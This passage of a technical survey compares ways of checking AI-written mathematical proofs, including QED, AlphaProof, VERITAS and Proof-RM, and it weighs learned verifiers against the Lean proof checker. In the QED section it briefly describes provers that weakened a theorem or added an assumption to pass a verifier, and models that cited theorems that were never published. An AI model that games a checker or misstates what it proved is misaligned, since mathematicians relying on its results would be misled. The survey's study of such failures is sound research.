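Of the 200 verifier-approved responses that were graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed. If all 488 responses the verifier did not approve were also wrong, it approved 137 of 625 wrong responses, or 22%, and the rate was higher if some of the 488 were right. This rate is per problem, after Aletheia had made several attempts to satisfy the verifier, so the rate for a single candidate was probably lower. Such a verifier works tolerably well on exercises that the generator can usually solve, but on these 700 open problems, most of them beyond the generator, wrong approvals outnumbered right ones by more than two to one.

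The count fell from 63 to 13 because the other 50 responses, though valid, solved misread or badly stated problems. Many of these solutions were trivial. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have solved this difficulty. Of the 13, five were apparently new solutions to all or part of a problem. Aletheia had rediscovered known results in three cases and had found existing solutions in the literature in the other five. As many as nine solutions had seemed new before the team finished searching the literature, and this search took more effort than checking the proofs.

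The verifier was still useful as a filter. It cut 700 responses, too many for a small team to read carefully, to a manageable 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then narrowed these to 27 for closer study. A learned verifier used this way has to reject most of the worthless responses without losing many valuable ones, but its approval doesn't have to settle whether a result is true.

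### QED's 17 accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better record for a stricter system. QED is an open-source set of cooperating AI agents that works from a problem statement alone. Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution, and QED completed five. The experts judged all five original and correct, and compared three of them to work in established specialist journals. Each project cost about $50 to $1,000 to run.

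QED's verifier sees the problem and the proof but not the prover's reasoning. It first compares the problem statement word by word with what the proof establishes, because models sometimes weakened a conclusion or added an assumption and then proved the easier theorem, a simple form of verifier hacking. The verifier then checks that the proof is complete, that each cited source exists and contains the quoted theorem, and that the theorem's conditions hold in this proof. It also checks how the main claim depends on smaller ones. Only a proof that passes all these checks goes on to a step-by-step reading.

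The citation check addresses the risk that an ordinary proof may rely on a theorem nobody ever published, whereas a Lean proof must derive everything it uses. Feng and colleagues found that web search reduced Aletheia's invented references but left subtler errors, such as citing a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" it does not contain. When An and colleagues removed the citation check from QED, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes.

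The prover must also tag every original, nontrivial step and spell it out in full. Without this rule, it worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound on two probability problems that required both. In five single attempts at each problem, GPT-5.5 Pro without QED produced no complete proof.

In runs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts upheld. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, a verifier whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would have all 17 upheld about once in 20 tries. The proofs probably weren't independent, since QED completed only five projects and several of the accepted proofs must have come from the same project.

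An and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, but 0 out of 17 is the share of approvals that were wrong. Calculating the false positive rate would require knowing how many of the 214 candidates were wrong, and An and colleagues do not say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. QED might therefore have avoided wrong approvals partly by rejecting correct proofs. An and colleagues also found, during development, that a model tends to overlook subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, even in a separate call. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked all 214 candidates, so the result is more impressive than it would have been with a different generator, but also more in need of replication.

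### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Running a verifier several times on a proof and taking the majority verdict does little to make it stricter. If the verifier has a 30% chance of catching a subtle fault in each reading, then over 12 independent readings it has only about a 4% chance of catching the fault in a majority of them, but a 98.6% chance of catching it at least once. *Pessimistic verification* therefore rejects a proof if the verifier finds a fault in any reading. However, a single unfounded objection is then enough to reject a correct proof. If the verifier has a 2% chance of raising one in each reading, it will reject a correct proof 21% of the time over 12 readings.

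Huang and colleagues reduced the number of readings with a progressive version, in which the verifier reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. They tested it on 1,000 olympiad-level solutions that people had graded. With a single reading, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the flawed ones (calculated from the published scores). With up to seven progressive readings, it accepted 85% of the correct proofs and 18% of the flawed ones.

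Some of those wrong rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues examined samples of proofs that the human graders had marked correct and the progressive method had rejected:

| Model | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

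Most objections from the three stronger models identified real problems, while nearly all of those from Qwen, a smaller open model, were baseless. Strictness therefore leads to far fewer unwarranted rejections with a good model than with a weak one. Each sample contains only 10 or 20 proofs, and Huang and colleagues were judging their own method, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance.

Better checking also helped the generator. On the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 parallel readings, and 22 when it revised them after progressive readings. The progressive version used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering directly, but fewer than the parallel version. On one problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

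### Checking a proof in blocks

*Pseudo-formalization* divides a proof by its logical structure rather than into halves and quarters, which can separate a step from the assumptions it needs. A language model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as a set of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them. It also records which modules depend on which, and these dependencies cannot be circular. A verifier then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of earlier modules as given. Another model call decides which of the verifier's objections matter.

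The modules resemble the lemmas of a Lean project, but no kernel checks them. Rewriting the proof can also introduce or remove errors, so the system can compare the new version with the original and repair discrepancies. The advantage is that the modules can cite published theorems and use concepts that no formal library contains.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced corrections. It missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, even after eight runs per paper. Reading each paper as a whole also missed about 40% or more of them, and it raised more objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been valid, since authors announce only the errors they know about.

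They turned to First Proof for a test with better labels. In this project, mathematicians set AI systems questions from their own unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released the first ten questions and kept their answers encrypted for a short time so that no system could look them up. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the solutions by OpenAI's internal model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The organisers did not grade that round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal benchmark that they ran between March and June 2026, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions without knowing their origin. Each submission had two or three referees. Blind expert review is close to the best evidence available on whether an ordinary-language proof is right, but it takes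 too much expert time to use on every output of a search.

From these reports, Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 distinct errors among them, and three were essentially flawless. A single run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in the rewritten proofs and 54% in the originals. About 77% of its objections to the rewritten proofs matched an error that the referees had found, nearly the same share as for the originals. Further runs raised the share of errors found to 71%.

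An improvement from 54% to 66% is about three more errors out of 24. The selection left out every proof on which the referees disagreed, and those are probably the hardest to judge. Another language model decided whether each objection matched a referee's. Three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often the method would reject good work. One of the strongest models of mid-2026 still missed about a third of the errors that referees had found in research-level proofs. But a verifier can reject a flawed proof after finding only one of its errors, so fewer than a third of the flawed proofs might get through.

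### Pooling verifiers and training better ones

Unlike the methods above, which ask one model to read more carefully, Weaver pools several verifiers, estimates how reliable each is from the pattern of their agreements, and gives the better ones more weight. It ranks candidates rather than rejecting them, but it can still choose a wrong answer over a correct one. Curves fitted to its results in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* suggest that, on college-level questions answered by a small generator, Weaver's accuracy would level off at about 84% with unlimited samples, while majority voting would reach 72% and coverage 99%. On a harder set of questions, a simple unweighted pool would level off slightly above Weaver, at 72% compared with 69%. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that pooling closes a good part of the gap between voting and coverage on some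 tasks, and that elaborate weighting does not always help.

Proof-RM trains a verifier more directly, on a large and varied collection of proofs. Yang and colleagues started from contest problems with human solutions and had several models rewrite the solutions, prove the theorems afresh, or fill in steps the team had hidden. Filling in steps was especially useful because it produced subtle errors of the kind people make. Three language models then gave each proof a total of five verdicts, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from each combination of source, method and model, and the team dropped any combination where people disagreed with the judges' verdicts too often. This left 20,904 labelled proofs and took about 100 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to check every proof by hand.

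Training on right-or-wrong labels was unstable at first. It sometimes rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts that followed repetitive or incoherent reasoning, and the verifier gradually deteriorated. The remedy was to add another model that checked only for signs of such reasoning, not for mathematical errors, and to withhold the reward when it found any.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, raised accuracy on human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that supplied its training labels, scored about 75% on the same test. A verifier can therefore be more accurate than the models that labelled its training data, probably because their unanimous verdicts were more reliable than their individual ones. On a separate collection of proofs, the verifier reached 81.3%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash, so part of its lead was specific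 to the kind of proof it was trained on.

More than one verdict in six was still wrong, and requiring the labelling models to agree unanimously cannot remove errors they all share. *LeanPRM* instead bases its step labels on Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

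## The case for learned guidance inside a proof-checked search

Labels from Lean can make a learned verifier more accurate, but the verifier still only estimates whether a proof is correct. Many theorem provers therefore use the learned model to choose which steps to try and which unfinished proofs to continue, and accept a finished proof only if the proof checker passes it.

A learned model can be useful for guiding a proof search even if its error rate would be intolerable in the final check. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and a language model proposes six at each point, which gives about 60 million sequences to try. A guiding model that picks the best two tactics each time reduces these to 1,024. If it wrongly discards a tactic that the proof needs, the search takes longer or runs out of time, but it cannot return a false theorem because the proof checker still checks the result. If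 a learned verifier did the final check instead, it would let a wrong result through whenever it accepted a flawed proof.

### How AlphaProof searches

The best-known system of this type is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how they adapted AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go, to work in Lean. A position is a proof state (the current assumptions and remaining goals), and a move is a tactic. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, so the shortest proof scores highest.

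A network with three billion parameters reads the proof state and produces two outputs. The *policy* proposes tactics, six at a time. The *value function* estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. At each state, the search follows the tactic a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (N(a) + 1).

N(a) is the number of times the search has already followed a, N is the total for all tactics at that state, and c is a weight that grows slowly as visits accumulate. Q(a) depends on the estimated distance to the end of the proof. It is 1 if a is expected to finish the proof, about 0.91 if the estimate is ten tactics including a, and 0.61 if it is fifty. The rest of the formula favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. P(a) comes from the policy's probability for a, but the settings that Hubert and colleagues published flatten it so heavily that a tactic with a probability of 1% gets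 nearly the same weight as one with 50%. The policy therefore matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree, and the value function strongly influences which of them the search pursues.

Lean runs each proposed tactic, and the system discards those that fail. The network then estimates the value of the new state, and the search uses this estimate to update the values along the path to that state. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof values such a state by its hardest subgoal, so a goal that splits into parts needing three and eight tactics counts as eight tactics from completion. The search also favours the subgoal that looks hardest.

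During the search, AlphaProof takes shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a finished proof. For example, while it works on one subgoal, it closes the others with a private placeholder axiom. This is safe because the system checks every finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Training AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

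The network learned Lean's tactics from about 300,000 steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs. To give it much more practice, the team had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, a single attempt at translation was correct 60% of the time. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving a mistranslated statement. A scheduler chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each statement, and more often selected problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted.

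The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and greatly reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof practises on them while continuing to attempt the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam competition:

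| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Each gain required much more computing. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours takes 360 times as much computing and raises the solve rate by about 11 percentage points. Results also varied by subject. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

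At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, training on variants of each for two to three days, while the human contestants had only hours. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

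### Provers without a value function

AlphaProof's scores are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the value function contributed. *BFS-Prover* (2025) tested whether a prover could do well with a simpler method, best-first search, which always continues from the unfinished proof with the highest priority. The prover calculates priority from the probabilities the policy gave to the tactics used so far, so it needs no separate value function.

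Multiplying these probabilities would favour short attempts. Ten tactics with a probability of 50% each have a combined probability of about 0.1%, while two tactics at 10% each have 1%, although each step in the longer attempt is much more promising. *BFS-Prover* corrects for length to encourage deeper searches. It also uses Lean's error messages to train the policy to prefer productive tactics. It proved 72.95% of the miniF2F competition problems, the best published result at the time.

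A policy trained on successful proofs has learned a good deal about which tactics tend to advance a proof, and Lean immediately rejects tactics that fail. A value function can still help when several legal and plausible tactics lead to states of very different difficulty. It probably helps least when the policy is strong and the proofs are short.

More capable models also reduce the need for elaborate search. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked models to write programs in Lean and prove that the programs met a specification. In a plain loop, GPT-5.4 wrote an attempt, read Lean's response, looked up theorems in Mathlib and tried again. With up to 50 model calls per task, it solved 95.0% of 423 tasks. Yao compared this with a tree search in which one model directed several others and chose which should continue. The tree search solved more tasks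 of intermediate difficulty and used fewer tokens. The plain loop did better on the hardest tasks, where working without interruption helped.

### VERITAS and Lean's error messages

When a proof fails, Lean reports the line of each error, the reason for it and often the goal that remained at that point. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses all of this to guide a search with ordinary language models and no extra training. It first samples five complete proofs of a theorem. If all five fail, it cuts each one at the first error and keeps the steps before it as a possible starting point. A language model then tries to finish the proof from there, given the earlier attempts and Lean's messages. Another model, the Critic, estimates which unfinished proofs are promising and which theorems are worth a full search.

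One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that a whole number above 10 is at least 64 if it is both a square and a cube. All five initial proofs assumed that the number was below 64, then failed to show that its cube root was below 4. VERITAS kept the five steps before that failure. The model then proved the bound another way, by arguing that a cube root of 4 or more would make the number at least 64.

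Acharya and colleagues ran VERITAS on the 244 test problems of miniF2F with two inexpensive models, then removed one part at a time. The costs cover only the search that follows the five initial samples:

| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5: proved | Cost | GPT-6 Luna: proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, no search | 175 | – | 149 | – |
| Full VERITAS | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| One round of search | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |
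| No error messages | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
| No tree of partial proofs | 210 | $0.86 | 204 | $1.50 |
| No Critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |

Without the Critic, VERITAS proved slightly more theorems but spent about 40% more with Haiku and 26% more with Luna. The Critic's estimates were good. Across both models, VERITAS proved only 3 of the 52 theorems that the Critic gave less than a 10% chance, compared with 60 of the other 84. The Critic's mistakes caused VERITAS to miss a few proofs but could not make it accept an invalid one.

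Lean's messages added four or five theorems. VERITAS found 10 of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 without further use of a language model, by repairing failed samples with Lean's automatic tactics. Removing the tree made little difference, and no tree was more than four levels deep, so a value function would have had little to do. Differences of one or two theorems in the table are within the variation between runs. miniF2F is also fairly easy by current standards. On 55 harder combinatorics problems, Haiku proved 10 by sampling and 17 with VERITAS.

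### Scoring each tactic with Lean

Lean's feedback on individual steps can also guide training. An ordinary process reward model estimates whether each step of a solution is valid, but Lean can determine this for every tactic in a formal proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this feedback to add a score for each tactic to GRPO. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the success rate of the group of proofs from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO score, but only at the tactic's first token, which is normally its name.

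Suppose a proof has five tactics, the third fails, and a quarter of the proofs in its group succeed. The first two tactics then receive −0.30 and the other three −0.35. These values still discourage the valid steps in a failed proof, though slightly less than the invalid ones.

The gains were small. With 64 attempts per theorem, the prover STP-Lean proved 56.7% of miniF2F before this training. Training on whole-proof verdicts raised this to 57.9%, and adding the tactic scores raised it to 59.2%, about three more theorems. Training on tactic scores alone gave 56.8%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, none of the trained versions beat the original model's 19.1% with the same number of attempts. Ji and colleagues had likewise found no benefit from a more detailed reward based on Lean's error messages. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with a learned process reward model.

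The gains may be small partly because a legal tactic can still be a poor one. Suppose the goal is "a or b" and the only assumption is b. The tactic `left` legally changes the goal to a, which does not follow from b. Lean reports no error, but the proof has reached a dead end. Lean can therefore replace a process reward model only for checking whether a step is valid.

### How well models judge Lean proofs

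*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tests how well learned models can distinguish correct from incorrect Lean proofs. Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct proof and an incorrect attempt at the same theorem. Some incorrect attempts differ from a correct proof by one small change. Others include comments defending the faulty reasoning, contain typical model mistakes, bury an error in a long argument or use Python instead of Lean.

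The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs when it rated each proof separately. When it saw both proofs together, once in each order, it picked the correct one both times in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most models trained to write Lean proofs did far worse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it almost always chose the first proof regardless of which was correct.

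These models are about a year old, and Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the errors, which may have affected its own score. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark uses finished proofs, which Lean can check exactly. The low scores are a good reason to keep Lean as the final check, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can rank unfinished proofs, as guided search requires. The VERITAS Critic, using a newer model, performed a similar task well.

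### Training ordinary verifiers on formal errors

Formal tools can also help verifiers that read ordinary language. *LeanPRM* uses Lean for this purpose, and *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, called FoVer. In FoVer, language models write step-by-step solutions in a formal language. Z3, an automatic logic solver, labels the steps in logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle labels the steps in proofs about school-level word problems.

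Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model first derives B from A and "A implies B". Z3 looks for a case in which these premises are true and B is false, finds none, and labels the step correct. The model then derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds a case in which both are true and C is false, so it labels the step incorrect, even though C follows from the original premises. Sampled labels such as Math-Shepherd's could easily miss this error.

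Kamoi and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on ordinary-language reasoning. One test measured how often the verifier scored a correct step above a wrong one in mathematical solutions that people had labelled. Another had it choose the best of seven solutions:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
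| Ranking correct steps above wrong ones | 67.4% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Best of seven, mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Best of seven, whether one text follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Best of seven, puzzles such as sorting words | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Training on formal errors clearly made the models better at detecting errors in ordinary mathematics. It helped less with choosing among seven solutions, where a better verifier can help only if at least one solution is right and the old verifier would have picked a wrong one. On less mathematical tasks, the training substantially improved the Llama model but had almost no effect on the Qwen model.

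The training may also have made the verifiers too strict. In one solution, a harmless step rounded 5.444… to 5.44. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68. FoVer's verifiers can score unformalized arguments, but no proof checker confirms those scores.

### The need for a formal statement

However good its guidance, a proof-checked search cannot begin until someone has stated the problem in the checker's language. Experts had to do this for AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad, and a different system handled geometry because Mathlib was poorly suited to Olympiad-style problems in that field. AlphaProof's own translator was weakest in combinatorics, where it translated only a third of the sample problems correctly.

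Mistranslations that are harmless in training matter much more when someone wants the solution to a particular problem. If that problem is mistranslated, a better policy or value function would only help AlphaProof prove the wrong theorem sooner. A learned model can sometimes detect a bad statement. Several miniF2F problems are false or trivial as formalized, and the VERITAS Critic marked 9 theorems as false with Haiku and 12 with Luna. But VERITAS later proved one of these, so the Critic was wrong about that one.

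Competition problems use a fairly stable set of concepts, most of which Mathlib already contains. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be harder for AlphaProof because mathematicians keep introducing new concepts, and each needs a formal definition before a search can use it.

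## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one

Filtering candidates helps only if the verifier recognises right answers more reliably than the generator produces them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that many tasks are easier to check than to solve. For example, a Sudoku puzzle takes many attempts to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid.

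The standard example in computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a program only has to confirm that each point appears once and that the network contains the 20 links the route uses. To find a route by brute force, it might have to try 60 million billion of them. Cleverer methods exist, but unless P = NP, none can quickly find a route in every large network that has one. (P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe this is false, but nobody has proved it.)

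This argument is about exact checks and the worst case. Finding a route is easy in many networks, so checking may be only slightly easier than finding on the problems people want to solve. A learned verifier also estimates the result from patterns in its training data instead of performing the exact check, so it can be wrong even when that check is simple.

A model can judge answers well even when it cannot produce a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model scored the real cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it never generated a correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data. The score measured how much more probable a route had become during training. A correct route could therefore score higher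 if its probability rose from one in a billion to two in a billion, as long as the wrong route's probability rose by a smaller factor. The model would still almost never produce the correct route.

### Tasks with many right answers

If a question has exactly one right answer, a system that can produce it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. Judging is then no harder than producing, provided the comparison is easy. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, note that this argument fails when there are many right answers. They compare the set of right answers to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though its exact edge may still be hard to trace.

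Judging a computer program can be much harder than writing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. A verifier can avoid this problem by rejecting every unclear program and requiring a simpler one. A proof checker that requires a proof that the program stops does something similar, but it also rejects good programs that come without one. A learned verifier has to recognise the unclear cases itself, which is harder if the generator is searching for programs that only look clear. Judging can still be easy when there are many right answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but checking the last digit is enough to identify one.

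Judging can also be harder than producing when a system has to learn from examples what counts as valid. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a learner that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language. Detecting a generator's invalid sentences is then as hard as identifying the whole language, which is harder than generating valid sentences. If the learner also sees invalid sentences labelled as such, detection eventually becomes possible for any language. This is a theoretical reason to train verifiers on wrong answers as well as right ones.

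### What a verifier of partial answers can save

Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of 20 zeros, and each call to the generator produces one digit, picked at random from 0 and 1. A verifier that sees only finished strings will reject about a million of them on average before one passes, which takes about 21 million calls. If the verifier can reject each wrong digit as it appears, the average is 40 calls.

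*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that some tasks are intractable without a verifier of partial answers, even though finished answers are easy to check. In one construction, a generator writes random 0s and 1s, then adds a last digit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence, when it makes the number even. Checking a finished string only requires counting its 1s. But to find the one string with an even number of 1s that the generator can write, an algorithm has to guess the secret sequence, which takes hundreds of trillions of attempts for strings of 50 digits. Another example, a version of the knapsack problem, asks for a selection from a list of whole numbers that adds up to a given total. Checking the sum is easy, but finding the selection is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every list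 unless P = NP.

The theory's ideal verifier can always determine whether a partial answer can still become a right one. With such a verifier, the system can easily solve the knapsack problem by going through the list and keeping each number that leaves the total reachable. But deciding whether the total remains reachable is itself a knapsack problem, so the system makes fewer calls to the generator by moving the hard computation to the verifier. AlphaProof's value function, which estimates how far an unfinished proof is from completion, performs the same difficult task and can only approximate the ideal verifier.

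An imperfect verifier of partial answers can still help. Botta and colleagues used a trained verifier to guide a model writing test cases for Python functions. After a rejection, the model erased its last few tokens and rewrote them with its most probable choices. This method produced more accurate and more varied output with less computing than the simpler sampling methods they tried.

### Learning to reject every faulty argument

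Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples a verifier needs. They assume that a perfect verifier exists somewhere in a known family of |H| candidates. The learner sees random arguments, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step, and picks a candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on similar arguments is at most ε after

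(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a family of a million candidates, with δ and ε both at 1%, this is about 1,840.

Training a verifier on sample arguments takes few resources, but the guarantee covers only arguments from the same source as the training examples. When the verifier rejects a step, the generator will replace it and try again. The new arguments are no longer typical of that source, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and the generator can keep trying until a faulty one passes.

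Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a stronger goal, a verifier that rejects every faulty argument on most problems, regardless of how the argument was produced. About 1,840 training problems are still enough if the learner sees every correct solution to each one and the set of possible steps is finite. The learner can then use any departure from those solutions as an example of an error.

Most theorems have many proofs, but a dataset may contain only one proof of each. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to learn a verifier then grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. With a million candidates, learning a verifier that rejects faulty proofs and accepts at least half of the correct ones requires more than 250,000 examples. A safe method is to accept a proof only if every candidate that fits the examples accepts it. This method never accepts a faulty proof,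 but it may reject many correct ones until it has seen enough examples.

Some families of verifiers are much easier to learn. Suppose the only unknown is which of 20 rules of inference are valid. There are about a million possible sets of valid rules, but the verifier can allow only the rules it has seen in correct proofs, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than the number of possible sets. A formal proof checker needs no examples because its designers supply the rules. For a neural network that reads ordinary language, nobody can confirm that a perfect verifier is among the functions it could learn, so these guarantees do not carry over directly.

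The gap between judging and producing can also disappear if the verifier is too informative. Suppose each problem has one acceptable solution and the verifier rejects any step that departs from it. A system can then generate the solution one step at a time, trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one. This is fast if there are few possible steps to try, so building the verifier is about as hard as building the generator. The gap can return if the verifier only has to judge finished solutions.

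### Measuring the gap in language models

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model improves its accuracy by filtering its own answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 54 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, a gap of 9 points.

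The results for the Qwen-2 family, whose sizes are in billions of parameters, show how much the gap depends on the task. Each cell gives the accuracy before filtering, followed by the gap in percentage points:

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 26.2%, +0.2 | 48.8%, +1.3 | 76.4%, +2.4 | 81.7%, +2.5 |
| Trivia questions | 6.5%, −0.1 | 13.9%, 0.0 | 29.1%, +0.8 | 41.5%, +0.3 |
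| 4×4 Sudoku | 0.7%, −0.1 | 0.6%, 0.0 | 2.1%, −0.1 | 8.8%, +17.0 |

A few lines of code can check a 4×4 Sudoku perfectly, but the three smaller models gained nothing from checking their own grids, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy. On trivia there was almost no gap at any size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for judging its guess. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the sizes at which a gap appears are out of date. The Sudoku result still clearly shows that models can struggle to judge answers that a short program can check exactly.

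When Song and colleagues used different models to generate and judge, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger generators, whose mistakes were harder to detect. Combining several ways of asking for a verdict also widened the gap. The 72B model's gap on word problems rose from about 2.5 points to 3.7 when an answer had to pass three kinds of check.

Chandak and colleagues found that models' accuracy at judging and at answering was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with up to ten answer options. But to pass a question in the judging test, a model had to accept the right option and reject all the others. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 60% of questions with ten options. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that judging a single option is as hard as answering the question.

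### Recalling facts and recognising them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define the gap differently, by comparing how often a model answers a question correctly with how often it correctly judges someone else's answer. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because the models' ability to answer declined faster than their ability to judge. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

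Newer commercial models showed similar gaps on real facts. For NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it separately judges two proposed scores for a game, one right and one wrong, and its errors are independent, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept true ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a cheap verifier.

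These results seem to conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found almost no gap on trivia. The difference probably arises because Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible, but it may more easily reject a false answer from someone else. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model's verdicts help it choose among its own answers, so their results do not show that best-of-n would work well on facts.

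### Training a model on its own verdicts

A model that can filter its own answers can also train on those it accepts and repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school word problems. The gap between judging and producing answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. At that point, the models' verdicts no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though some of the remaining answers could still be wrong. For the smaller models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to present answers in the required format.

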